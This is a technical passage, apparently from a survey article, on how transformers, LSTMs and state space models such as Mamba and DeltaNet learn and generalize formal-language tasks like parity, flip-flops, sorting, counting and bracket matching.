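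Shortcuts are correct methods, and training finds them fairly easily. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with strings of 100 symbols, and for each automaton the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new strings from the same distribution. However, the parity shortcut depends on the total number of ones, which the automaton never uses. With ordinary activation functions, the feedforward part must learn separately whether each total is odd or even. Fewer than one in a billion random 100-bit strings have more than 80 ones, so the network gets no training on those totals.

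This predicts errors on strings of the trained length with unusual counts. Liu and colleagues found such errors in transformers, whose accuracy fell as the proportion of 1s moved away from one half. The errors occurred on counts that were rare in training, and LSTMs made none. The transformers also failed on longer strings. Randomly shifting positions during training helped but didn't fully solve the problem, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the cause. When the network was trained to write out each state, with its attention biased towards recent symbols, it learned the step-by-step method, which did generalize.

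Larger pretrained models may also tend to use parallel strategies rather than sequential ones. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) attributes their failures on longer variable-assignment programs mainly to this tendency, which remains even after fine-tuning on the task.

### Sporadic errors on a one-bit memory

The flip-flop is a stricter test of memory than parity because it involves no counting. In the 2023 experiments, each string consists of instructions paired with bits. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" leaves memory unchanged, and the bit after "read" must equal the most recently written one. For example, after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the only correct next symbol is 0. Every string starts with a write, ends with a read, and has 256 instruction-bit pairs, or 512 symbols.

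The training strings had 10% writes, 10% reads and 80% ignores. Liu and colleagues tested strings of the same length with two other mixes, so new positions could not have caused any failures. All the test strings were possible under the training distribution, but many were extremely unlikely.

| | Training | Sparse test | Dense test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ignores | 80% | 98% | 10% |
| Average writes per string | 26 | 3.5 | 115 |
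| Chance of no write in 100 instructions | 1 in 38,000 | 37% | practically zero |

The standard network in these experiments had six layers and 19 million parameters. It made no errors on about 26,500 reads from the training distribution, but most runs made occasional errors on the sparse and dense tests. The number of errors varied between runs and even between nearby points in the same run. Liu and colleagues call these errors attention glitches.

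A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters made no errors on either test in any of 100 runs, after training on a twentieth as much data.

Memory limited to recent symbols cannot explain the glitches. A network that ignored everything beyond a short window would guess at random whenever the last write fell outside it, but the transformers answered most such reads correctly. They also made mistakes on dense strings, where the last write is usually only a few instructions away. Dilution may contribute to those mistakes, since attention can be spread over more than four times as many writes in a dense string as in a training string.

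Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers while looking for a way to prevent these errors. Making the network larger had no consistent effect. More data from the same distribution, or more training on it, reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones. Heavy dropout on the input vectors and penalties for spread-out attention sometimes cut errors by a factor of ten or more. None of these changes reliably eliminated the errors, and networks with sharpened attention sometimes concentrated it on the wrong write instruction.

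Adding rare cases to the training data worked far better. When Liu and colleagues trained on an equal mix of ordinary, sparse and dense strings, errors fell sharply on all three, though only 6 of 25 runs made none. But these were no longer out-of-distribution tests.

Later theory explains part of this. The flip-flop has no C-RASP program, so Huang and colleagues' guarantee for rules with such programs does not cover it. Liu and colleagues give a two-layer transformer that solves the task exactly for a fixed length T, but its attention weights grow in proportion to T log T. They must grow this fast because the latest write has to score higher than an earlier one, and the distance between them may be only a tiny fraction of the string's length. Multiplying attention scores by log n is therefore not enough to fix this construction.

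We can't infer from any of this how many errors a trained network will make at length 512, where correct weights do exist. The rarity of the difficult strings probably matters more at that length, because errors on such rare strings barely affect the training loss.

### Different runs, different rules

Two networks with the same architecture and data can learn different methods. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists, usually of 16 different whole numbers. They kept the order of the training data fixed and changed only the initial weights. Every network they analysed sorted lists of the training length perfectly.

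When the second attention layer was removed from each trained network, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the others got almost no list right. With both layers in place, only the networks that needed both sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

The difference came from numbers that are close together. If the numbers run from 1 to 512, the number one higher than a given entry is also in a random list of 16 about 3% of the time. In a list of 256, this happens half the time. The one-stage networks could not sort runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists, but such runs were too rare in training to affect their accuracy. In the two-stage networks, the first layer handled most of the small gaps and the second layer handled the larger ones.

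Using more layers is not necessarily safer. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the one-stage solutions generalized better. The researchers could steer networks towards either sorting method by changing the scale of each layer's initial weights, but choosing the right scale requires knowing first which method is better for the task.

The order of the training data matters too. Zhou and colleagues trained ten addition networks with different initial weights and the same data order. All were perfect on numbers of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on 100-digit numbers varied widely. When the researchers combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders, results also varied with the order, though some initial weights did well with nearly any order. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that initial weights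 and data order influenced out-of-distribution accuracy about equally. Changing only one of them could shift that accuracy by more than 90 percentage points without affecting accuracy within the training distribution.

A single failed run is therefore weak evidence against an architecture. Before changing the architecture, it makes sense to train with several seeds and test each network on longer strings and on rare strings of the training length.

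| Error pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or confidence declines gradually with length, and attention spreads out | Attention dilution | Scale scores by log n; try more dropout |
| Errors begin just past the training length, or the network uses symbols next to the right ones | Unfamiliar positions | Randomize positions; mark matching symbols |
| Attention is sharp but moves to the wrong place as strings get longer | Position outweighs content in the scores | Change the encoding; train on longer strings |
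| Errors occur at the training length when counts or gaps are unusual | A shortcut that depends on values rarely seen in training | Add such strings; train the network to write out each state |
| Isolated errors remain on rare arrangements, even in larger networks | Too few rare cases in training, or a rule that suits transformers poorly | Add rare cases; use a recurrent network |
| Runs with equal training loss differ widely on long strings | Different seeds led to different methods | Train several networks and select on long and rare strings, then retest on new ones |

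## Tracking state with recurrent networks and state space models

A recurrent network can follow a finite-state rule at any length if it gets every step right. Suppose each state of the automaton has its own region of hidden-state values, and the update always moves a value into the region of the correct next state. Then the network is correct after the first symbol, and if it is correct after t symbols, it is also correct after t + 1. Short strings can be enough to train such an update because they contain every kind of step. For example, parity has two states and two symbols, so it has four possible steps, all of which occur in strings of two symbols.

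This argument fails if the values slowly drift out of their regions. Suppose a network stores parity as +1 for even and −1 for odd, but has learned to multiply by −0.99 at each 1 instead of −1. The stored value's magnitude shrinks to 0.37 after 100 ones and 0.007 after 500. Its sign is still correct, but the layers that read it were trained only on magnitudes close to 1 and may misread it. A non-linear network can prevent this drift. If its update ends with a steep squashing function, a value of 0.99 returns almost exactly to 1 at every step, so the errors don't add up.

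### What parallel training costs

Linear recurrent networks give up the squashing function in exchange for parallel training. A linear step turns the state h into A₁h + b₁. A second step then gives

A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

which has the same form as a single step. Hardware can therefore merge neighbouring steps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and cover 1,024 steps in ten rounds. Steps with a squashing function between them do not merge this way. According to *M²RNN*, there are methods that solve for all the states of a non-linear network at once, but they need repeated passes and a lot of memory. The version that is practical restricts the network's matrix so much that it loses expressive power.

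Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that one linear recurrent layer can recognize any regular language if each symbol can have any matrix. In their construction, the state vector has one entry for each state of the automaton, with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere, and each symbol's matrix moves the 1 to the next state.

Merging two steps means multiplying two matrices, which takes about two million multiplications for full 128 × 128 matrices but only 128 for diagonal ones, which are zero everywhere off the diagonal. Early state space models therefore restricted the matrix to reduce computation. S4 uses the same matrix for every symbol, while Mamba uses a diagonal matrix whose entries depend on the symbol and lie between 0 and 1.

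### Limits of the early models

These restrictions remove much of the advantage over transformers. Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba, with a fixed number of layers, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that extends AC⁰ with gates that check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. Transformers have the same limit. If the conjecture about circuits that rules out fixed-depth shortcuts for non-soluble rules is true, none of these networks can track arbitrary rearrangements of five items at every length. Nor could they track a chess position from a list of moves, because a sequence of legal-looking moves can encode any rearrangement of five pieces.

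Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on three tracking tasks with 60 states each: addition modulo 60, a soluble task in which order matters, and the 60 rearrangements of five items that take an even number of swaps. They measured how many layers each architecture needed to get at least 90% of strings entirely right at the length it trained on. An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer on all three tasks. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the strings got longer on both tasks in which order matters. The theory predicts this only for the task with five items. The experiment does not show whether these networks cannot express a fixed-depth solution to the soluble task or training does not find it.

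Mamba can implement a flip-flop, on which transformers make sporadic errors. At a "write", the matrix entry is close to 0, which erases the old value, and the added term supplies the new one. At a "keep", the entry is 1 and the added term is 0. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved that state space models can express every aperiodic rule and some rules that need counters, but that Mamba cannot compute parity at every length with finite precision.

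The counting results depend on numerical precision. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) show in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* that state space models with a fixed number of bits per value recognize only regular languages, while those with unbounded precision can count and recognize some non-regular languages.

### How a negative eigenvalue computes parity

When a Mamba-like network reads a string of 1s, a coordinate of its state follows hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b, with the same a and b at every step. If 0 ≤ a < 1, the state moves steadily towards a fixed value. If a = 1, it either stays the same or changes by b at each step. The parity automaton alternates between two states on this input, which the coordinate can't do in either case. With a = −1 and b = 1, a coordinate that starts at 0 does alternate, becoming 1, then 0, then 1 again.

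Adding up the 1s, as in the transformer's shortcut for parity, also gives the answer, but the total needs more and more bits.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended this reasoning to non-diagonal matrices. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. They proved that a linear recurrent network with finite precision can compute parity at every length only if at least one of its matrices has an eigenvalue that is negative or not a real number.

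They applied this to DeltaNet, a linear network that treats its state as a memory of key–value pairs. Each symbol supplies a key k of length 1, a value v and a strength β. The network moves the value stored under k towards v:

Hₜ = (I − βkkᵀ)Hₜ₋₁ + βkvᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and kkᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along k. Applying the update matrix to k itself gives

(I − βkkᵀ)k = k − βk(kᵀk) = (1 − β)k

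because kᵀk = 1. A vector u at right angles to k has kᵀu = 0, so the matrix leaves it unchanged. The matrix therefore has eigenvalue 1 − β along k and 1 in every other direction.

In the original DeltaNet, β lies between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative. Grazzi and colleagues multiply β by 2. At β = 2 the eigenvalue along k is −1, so the matrix is a reflection that flips the sign of the state's component along k. No eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value, so repeated updates cannot make the state grow without bound.

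To compute parity, the network can store +1 along k at the start, set β = 0 at each 0, and set β = 2 at each 1. The table compares this with smaller values of β on the string 1101.

| Symbol read | β = 0.5 at each 1 | β = 1 at each 1 | β = 2 at each 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | −1 |

The string has three 1s, so the correct answer is "odd", and only the last column ends with a negative sign.

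Mamba needs a similar change, replacing each diagonal entry s with 2s − 1. Neither change adds any computation. Grazzi and colleagues trained both versions of each network on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The table gives the best score from three runs, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sLSTM is a recent non-linear relative of the LSTM.

| Network | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
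|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Mamba, original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Mamba, negative eigenvalues allowed | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| DeltaNet, original | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| sLSTM | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

With the change, both networks solve parity, as the theory predicts, but DeltaNet improves much more than Mamba on modular arithmetic. The last task requires a stack, so the theorems about regular languages do not apply to it.

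The modification helps less on ordinary text. Grazzi and colleagues also trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The modified models had slightly worse validation loss than the originals and about the same benchmark scores, though the modified DeltaNet was better at predicting code and mathematics.

### Products of reflections

A sign flip repeats every two steps, so it cannot count modulo 3. Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo any number other than a power of two requires a matrix, or a product of several matrices, with a non-real eigenvalue. Diagonal matrices with real entries don't meet this requirement, because they and their products have only real eigenvalues.

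A network that applies two reflections per symbol can count symbols modulo 3, because two reflections together make a rotation by twice the angle between their mirrors. With mirrors 60 degrees apart, each symbol rotates the state by 120 degrees, so three symbols return it to where it started.

Reflections can also swap variables. If k has entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 and β is 2, then

I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

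which exchanges the two entries of the state. Any rearrangement of m items takes at most m − 1 swaps, so a product of m − 1 such matrices can carry it out in one step.

Grazzi and colleagues tested this with five items, training on strings of 32 symbols. When every symbol swapped at most two items, a one-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully, while a five-layer DeltaNet without them worked only slightly beyond the training length. When a symbol could rearrange all five items, every network they tried failed before length 30. Mamba did poorly on every version of the task, with or without negative eigenvalues.

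In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) apply several DeltaNet updates for each symbol, each with its own key and strength, so computation grows in proportion to the number of updates. They trained one-layer networks on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements and tested them on sequences of up to 512. Tracking three items required two updates per symbol and tracking five required four, as the theory predicts. Four items required only two updates, rather than the three given by the general theorem, because the 24 rearrangements of four items correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, and two reflections can produce any rotation in three dimensions. The trained network seems to have found this solution. In one head, both strengths were close to 2, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the keys.

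Adding layers was less effective than adding updates. Siems and colleagues proved that a two-layer DeltaNet can track rearrangements of three items, but the two-layer networks they trained did so poorly. Even five-layer networks did not learn to track rearrangements of four items.

Diagonal networks can also rotate the state if their entries are complex numbers. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, AUSSM. A single AUSSM layer can track any group in which order does not matter, but it cannot implement a flip-flop. A network that alternates AUSSM and Mamba layers can track the soluble rules.

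The table summarizes what the main designs can express in exact arithmetic, given enough layers.

| Update matrix | Example | Finite-state rules |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, entries from 0 to 1 | Mamba | Aperiodic rules only |
| Diagonal, entries from −1 to 1 | Modified Mamba | Also parity, but not counting modulo 3 |
| I − βkkᵀ, β up to 1 | DeltaNet | All aperiodic rules, but not parity |
| I − βkkᵀ, β up to 2 | Modified Gated DeltaNet | All |
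| Product of several such matrices, β up to 2 | DeltaProduct | All, often with fewer layers |

Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the whole state by a number between 0 and 1 at each step, so it can forget everything at once.

Even when these networks are expressive enough in theory, they can still do worse than an LSTM in practice. In *Yggdrasil*, Santoni (2026) trained networks on five state-tracking tasks. LSTMs solved all five, while DeltaProduct with four updates per symbol solved four. In a linear layer, the current symbol alone usually determines the matrix that updates the state. This is a weakness because, to remember the first symbol of a string, a layer has to store a 1 at the start but ignore an identical 1 later. Santoni proves that a single linear layer cannot do this if its matrices never enlarge the state and it reaches only finitely many states. In his network, Yggdrasil, each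 layer's matrix depends on the state of the layer below. Yggdrasil solved all five tasks and still trains in parallel.

### When rounding helps

The parity theorem assumes exact multiplication, which real hardware does not perform. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that, with suitable rounding, a Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues can recognize (aa)\*, the strings with an even number of a's.

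A small example shows how this is possible. Take the matrix [0.8 0.2; 0.2 0.8], whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0.6, and apply it repeatedly to the state (3, 2). In exact arithmetic the state becomes (2.8, 2.2), then (2.68, 2.32), and approaches (2.5, 2.5). Now suppose the network rounds each product to a whole number before adding:

- The first entry is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2, or 2.4 + 0.4, which rounds to 2 + 0 = 2.
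- The second entry is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2, or 0.6 + 1.6, which rounds to 1 + 2 = 3.

The state is now (2, 3), and by symmetry the next step returns it to (3, 2). It alternates forever, as parity requires.

Earlier theory did not predict that recurrent models without negative eigenvalues would learn StateBench's soluble tasks, and this result may help explain why they did. But the proof shows only that a suitable network exists, so the trained models may have used another method. A method that depends on rounding could also fail if the same weights run at a different precision.

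Integer arithmetic can also prevent drift. Santoni gives a linear network that tracks rearrangements of five items by rearranging the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Every value it computes is a small integer, so no error builds up however long the input is. A trained DeltaNet lacks this guarantee, because a β slightly below 2 shrinks the state slightly at every flip.

### How much data each architecture needs

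An architecture that can express a rule may still need a lot of data to learn it. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared how many training strings a transformer and an LSTM needed to learn parity, counting a number as sufficient if at least one of 15 runs succeeded. Even when training gave the correct running state after every symbol, the transformer needed 27 strings when the maximum length was 5 and 11,700 when it was 30. The LSTM needed 4 strings at the shorter length and 2 at the longer one. Longer strings contain more labelled steps, but only the LSTM needed fewer strings as the maximum length increased.

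The results for addition modulo 5 with strings of up to 20 symbols depend heavily on when the network outputs the running totals. The dense linear network in the table has an unrestricted matrix that depends on the symbol.

| When the network gives the running totals | Transformer | LSTM | Dense linear network |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each symbol | 2 million | 80 | 10 |
| After the whole input | 1,700 | 68,100 | not learned |

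Transformers do better when they write the totals after the input, because they can look back at both the input and the previous total, while a recurrent network has only its state. Comparing the two architectures on one output format could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing them on the other format.

The transformer's advantage in the second format did not extend to longer strings. At twice the maximum training length, transformers scored close to chance in every setting. With a label after each symbol and training lengths drawn evenly, the LSTM and the dense linear network scored at least 0.98 for every modulus up to 100, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

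### Learning permutations from code

Most of these experiments give the network a label for the state at every step, but ordinary text has no such labels. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* uses a more realistic format. Its networks learn only by predicting the next token in records of Python sessions, where commands rearrange five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the result.

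Three networks, each with 280 million parameters, trained on 15,000 such records, with up to 64 commands and at most 8 between prints. The test used 128 commands and 16 between prints. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues tracked the variables reliably in all five runs, but the transformer and DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues did not.

The successful network used the mechanism that the theory describes. A single head consistently set β close to 2. Scaling down that head's β to remove its negative eigenvalues sharply reduced accuracy, while doing the same to any other head in that layer had no effect.

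Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, had difficulty even at the training length. After fine-tuning on sessions of 64 commands, it could follow simple swaps when prints were frequent, but lost track as prints became rarer. It never learned to follow arbitrary rearrangements.

Real code poses a further problem for linear networks because some updates are uncertain. For example, a program might swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. A network reading the program then has to keep a probability for each possible state. When a print statement rules out some states, the network must divide the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again, but a linear update cannot divide by its own state. Without this division, if every print rules out half of the remaining probability, the total after 100 prints is about 10⁻³⁰. A non-linear network can keep the total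 from shrinking by rescaling its state at each step.

### State tracking against recall

The algebra that makes DeltaNet useful for tracking also limits its memory. Writing under a key k leaves values stored under keys orthogonal to k unchanged, but an n-dimensional space has at most n mutually orthogonal directions. A head whose keys have 96 entries can therefore keep at most 96 values fully separate, however long the context. After that, new values interfere with old ones. Attention, by contrast, keeps the key and value of every token it can attend to, so its memory grows with the context.

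*M²RNN* reports that non-linear networks with vector states scored about 20 points lower on retrieval tasks than Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, which are linear networks with matrix states. Both linear networks did worse than transformers. The paper attributes the weakness of the non-linear networks mainly to their small states, not to non-linearity itself.

Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers. The Allen Institute for AI built Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, to compare a hybrid with a transformer at a realistic scale (Merrill, Li and colleagues, *Olmo Hybrid*, 2026). It closely follows an earlier transformer, Olmo 3. Three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues, and the fourth uses attention. The Gated DeltaNet layers replace Olmo 3 layers whose attention is limited to the most recent 4,096 tokens.

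Olmo Hybrid was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer. At the end of pretraining, it scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower in code (17.1 against 19.6). After further training on selected data, it scored higher in all the main categories, including code.

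On RULER, a benchmark of tasks with long inputs, the hybrid was worse at short lengths and better at long ones. Both models in the table used the same method to extend their context.

| Input length in tokens | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 |

This is good evidence that replacing most attention layers with recurrent ones need not harm a large model's recall. It is weaker evidence about state tracking, because the comparison does not separate the effect of negative eigenvalues from that of recurrence in general, and MMLU does not test whether a model follows an exact rule. Merrill, Li and colleagues prove that hybrids can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone, and offer a theory of why this greater expressive power should also make training more efficient. But in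 StateBench's tests of pretrained models, even hybrids did not reliably solve solvable tasks.

A hybrid can also include some non-linear recurrence. Like Gated DeltaNet, the M²RNN layer has a matrix as its state, but it applies a non-linear function at every step. Replacing one recurrent layer of an existing hybrid with an M²RNN layer improved accuracy about as much as replacing all of them, and barely slowed training.

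## Counting, nesting and copying: counters, stacks and tapes

Rules that count, nest or copy need more memory as the string gets longer, unlike finite-state rules. Checking aⁿbⁿ requires storing only one number. Checking that two types of bracket match, or that the second half of a string copies the first, can require storing one bit for every symbol read. This memory is a stack for brackets and a tape for copying.

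### How an LSTM counts

At each step, an LSTM updates its memory cell c by

cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g

An LSTM's forget gate f and input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed value g lies between −1 and 1. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that the cell becomes a counter when both gates equal 1. If g is +1 at each a and −1 at each b, the cell holds the number of unmatched a's. The gates and g come close to these values whenever their inputs are large and have the right sign, so the weights don't need to be precise.

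The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, has a single gate z for both jobs:

hₜ = z · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) · g

To keep all of its old value, a GRU must set its update gate z to 1, and then it adds nothing. Its state is always an average of values between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. A simple recurrent network squashes its state into the same range at every step. Either network could count in very small steps, but finite precision limits the number of distinct values between −1 and 1. An LSTM has a limit too, since a 32-bit floating-point number represents every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million, but trained LSTMs fail long before that.

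Rodríguez (2001) reported in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* that simple recurrent networks learn to count up and down over a limited range. Some of his networks stored the count in ways that were sensitive to small shifts in their state, which is a weakness on long strings.

Weiss and colleagues trained one-layer networks with ten hidden dimensions to accept or reject strings.

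| Language | Longest training strings | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | n = 100 | correct up to n = 256 | accepts one b too many from n = 39 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | n = 50 | correct up to n = 100 | accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² |

The GRU made these mistakes within its training range, even though training continued until the networks were perfect on held-out examples. The negative examples used lengths drawn independently, so few were one symbol away from being correct. On a test made of correct strings and near misses, the LSTM scored 100% on aⁿbⁿ and 98.6% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and the GRU scored 87% on both. In plots of the LSTM's memory, single cells rose and fell with the count, but the GRU's states showed no such pattern.

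### The early LSTM results

According to Gers and Schmidhuber's *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, LSTMs were the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language, aⁿbⁿcⁿ. In the 2001 study where an LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 30 worked up to n = 1,000, an LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ up to n = 40 worked up to n = 500. Lan and colleagues list the training sets as 16,000 strings for aⁿbⁿ and 51,000 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. They also note that the networks learned from the full set of legal next symbols at each position, which is more information than a language model gets.

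A follow-up shows how much the training range and method matter. In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained ten LSTMs on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with n from 1 to 10. On average the networks generalized up to n = 28, and the best reached n = 52. A small modern reproduction, cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, used a different optimizer and reached maximum n values between 18 and 29 in five runs.

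Gers and colleagues then replaced gradient descent with a Kalman filter, which bases each weight update on all the data so far. With the same architecture and training range, the average rose to 434 and the best run to 2,743. With another setting, one network was correct up to n = 10,000. This shows that LSTM weights that count far more accurately exist, but gradient descent on the same strings had not found them.

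### How a small leak breaks the count

If a counter rises by u at each a and falls by d at each b, it stands at n(u − d) after n of each, instead of 0. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 and falls by 0.98, which leaves 0.01n. If the output layer treats anything less than half a step from zero as zero, the count fails at n = 50. By the same reasoning, an LSTM that fails just after n = 256 has steps that differ by about 0.2%.

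A forget gate slightly below 1 does more damage, because it removes a fraction of the whole count at every step. With steps of exactly 1, the value left after n a's and n b's is

−(1 − fⁿ)² / (1 − f), or roughly −n²(1 − f)

The table shows where the remaining value reaches half a step.

| Size of the error | Steps up and down differ by this much | Forget gate is this far below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | n = 50 | n = 8 |
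| 0.001 | n = 500 | n = 23 |
| 0.0001 | n = 5,000 | n = 71 |

Doubling the range of the count therefore requires a gate four times closer to 1. As the gate approaches 1, its slope flattens, so the gradient used to train it shrinks.

Gers and colleagues found that some networks used counters that rose by slightly less for each a than they fell for each b, so that the value dropped below zero just as the last b arrived. For example, with steps of 0.99 up and 1 down, the value before the last b is 1 − 0.01n, which is positive only while n is below 100. For longer strings, the counter signals the end too early, so the mismatch that makes the end easy to detect also sets a maximum length.

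### Nesting and the differentiable stack

Counters cannot check two types of bracket at unlimited depth. After 30 symbols, three counters that change by at most one per step have 61³, or about 227,000, possible combinations of values. But 30 opening brackets of two types can come in 2³⁰, or about a billion, orders, and each order requires a different sequence of closing brackets. Adding a few states does not help, because the number of orders grows exponentially with length, while the number of combinations of counter values grows only polynomially.

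A Dyck language is the set of correctly nested strings of brackets, called Dyck-2 when there are two types of bracket. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) treats it as a stand-in for all context-free languages. The justification is Chomsky and Schützenberger's theorem that one can produce any context-free language by taking a Dyck language, keeping only the strings that obey some regular rule, and then renaming or erasing symbols.

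An ordinary stack either pushes a symbol or does not, so gradient descent cannot adjust the choice gradually. A differentiable stack mixes the possible actions. In a common version, which goes back to Joulin and Mikolov (2015), the network assigns "push", "pop" and "keep" weights that add up to 1. Each cell then receives the weighted average of the values the three actions would have put there.

Suppose a network processes the string ([]) and stores a round bracket as +1, a square bracket as −1 and an empty cell as 0. It always gives the correct action a weight of 0.9 and "keep" a weight of 0.1.

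| Symbol read | Correct action | Exact stack, top first | Soft stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | push +1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| [ | push −1 | −1, 1 | −0.81, 0.81 |
| ] | pop | 1 | 0.648, 0.081 |
| ) | pop | empty | 0.138, 0.008 |

In the third row, for example, the top cell is 0.9 × 0.81 from the pop plus 0.1 × (−0.81) from the old top, or 0.648. The sign of the top cell always matches the right bracket type, which is enough to determine the legal closing bracket. But the stack is not quite empty at the end, and the output layer has to treat 0.138 as zero.

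The blur gets worse with length because a small error at each step compounds, as it did in the linear network that multiplied its parity state by −0.99 instead of −1. The weights therefore have to be almost exactly 0 or 1 for the method to keep working on longer inputs.

Trained stack networks often only approximate the rule. Joulin and Mikolov's network, trained on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 19, worked up to n = 60, the longest length tested. In their BLISS benchmark, Lan and colleagues tested an LSTM with a stack on aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, which amounts to addition. After training with n up to 18 and m up to 20, it predicted at least 99.5% of the symbols that could be predicted with certainty, on strings up to a¹²⁰b¹²⁰c²⁴⁰, but it failed when they allowed no errors. None of the networks they tested, with or without a stack, reached the benchmark's lowest passing score on Dyck-2.

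### Brackets up to a fixed depth

Dyck-2 with nesting limited to k levels is a regular language, because the stack has only 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 possible contents. That is 15 for three levels and 2,047 for ten.

A transformer can represent these contents with counts instead of tracking each one as a separate state. It can find the depth at each position by subtracting the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. Then, for each depth, it can subtract the number of round brackets closed there from the number opened there. The difference is 1 if a round bracket is currently open at that depth and 0 otherwise. Doing the same for square brackets gives two counts per level, or 20 for ten levels.

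This is why bounded nesting has a C-RASP program. Nesting with a single bracket type needs no depth limit, because the program only has to check that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end. With two bracket types and no depth limit, the program would need an unlimited number of counts, and Hahn proved in 2020 that hard-attention transformers cannot solve this case.

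Random training data contains little evidence of how to handle deeper nesting. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses Dyck grammars in which a new bracket pair opens at each point in a string with probability 1/3. The chance that a string nests deeper than d levels is 1/(2ᵈ⁺² − 1), so only one string in 4,095 nests deeper than ten levels. A network that handles at most ten levels would therefore fit nearly all of this data.

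### When the stack has to guess

For some context-free languages, the right stack action depends on symbols that the network has not read yet. To recognize even-length palindromes such as abba, with no marker in the middle, the network should push during the first half and pop during the second, but nothing in the first half shows where it ends. A nondeterministic pushdown automaton handles this by guessing the midpoint, and it accepts a string if any sequence of guesses succeeds. The theorem about Dyck languages also relies on guessing, because renaming or erasing brackets can hide which ones were there. Solving Dyck-2 therefore doesn't imply that a network can recognize every context-free language.

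The soft stack in the table above averages the possible stacks into one, so it doesn't record which contents belong together. In 2020 DuSell and Chiang built a differentiable stack that keeps every possible run of a nondeterministic automaton, using a table that lets runs share common parts. Networks using it learned deterministic languages more reliably than earlier stack networks and fit nondeterministic ones better. But the time needed to fill in the table grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string ten times as long requires about a thousand times as much computation.

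### Why repeated symbols defeat copying

A tape makes copying simple because the network can write each symbol in a new cell, return to the first cell, and read the symbols in the same order. In Delétang and colleagues' study, the network with a tape was the only one that could duplicate long strings in a single pass.

A transformer can look back at the original string while copying, so it does not need to store the string. Huang and colleagues' copying results showed that it has trouble finding the right place when symbols repeat. If it has just written "ca" while copying "cabad", the last symbol, a, occurs twice in the original, followed once by b and once by d. Matching the last two symbols solves this case, because "ca" occurs only once.

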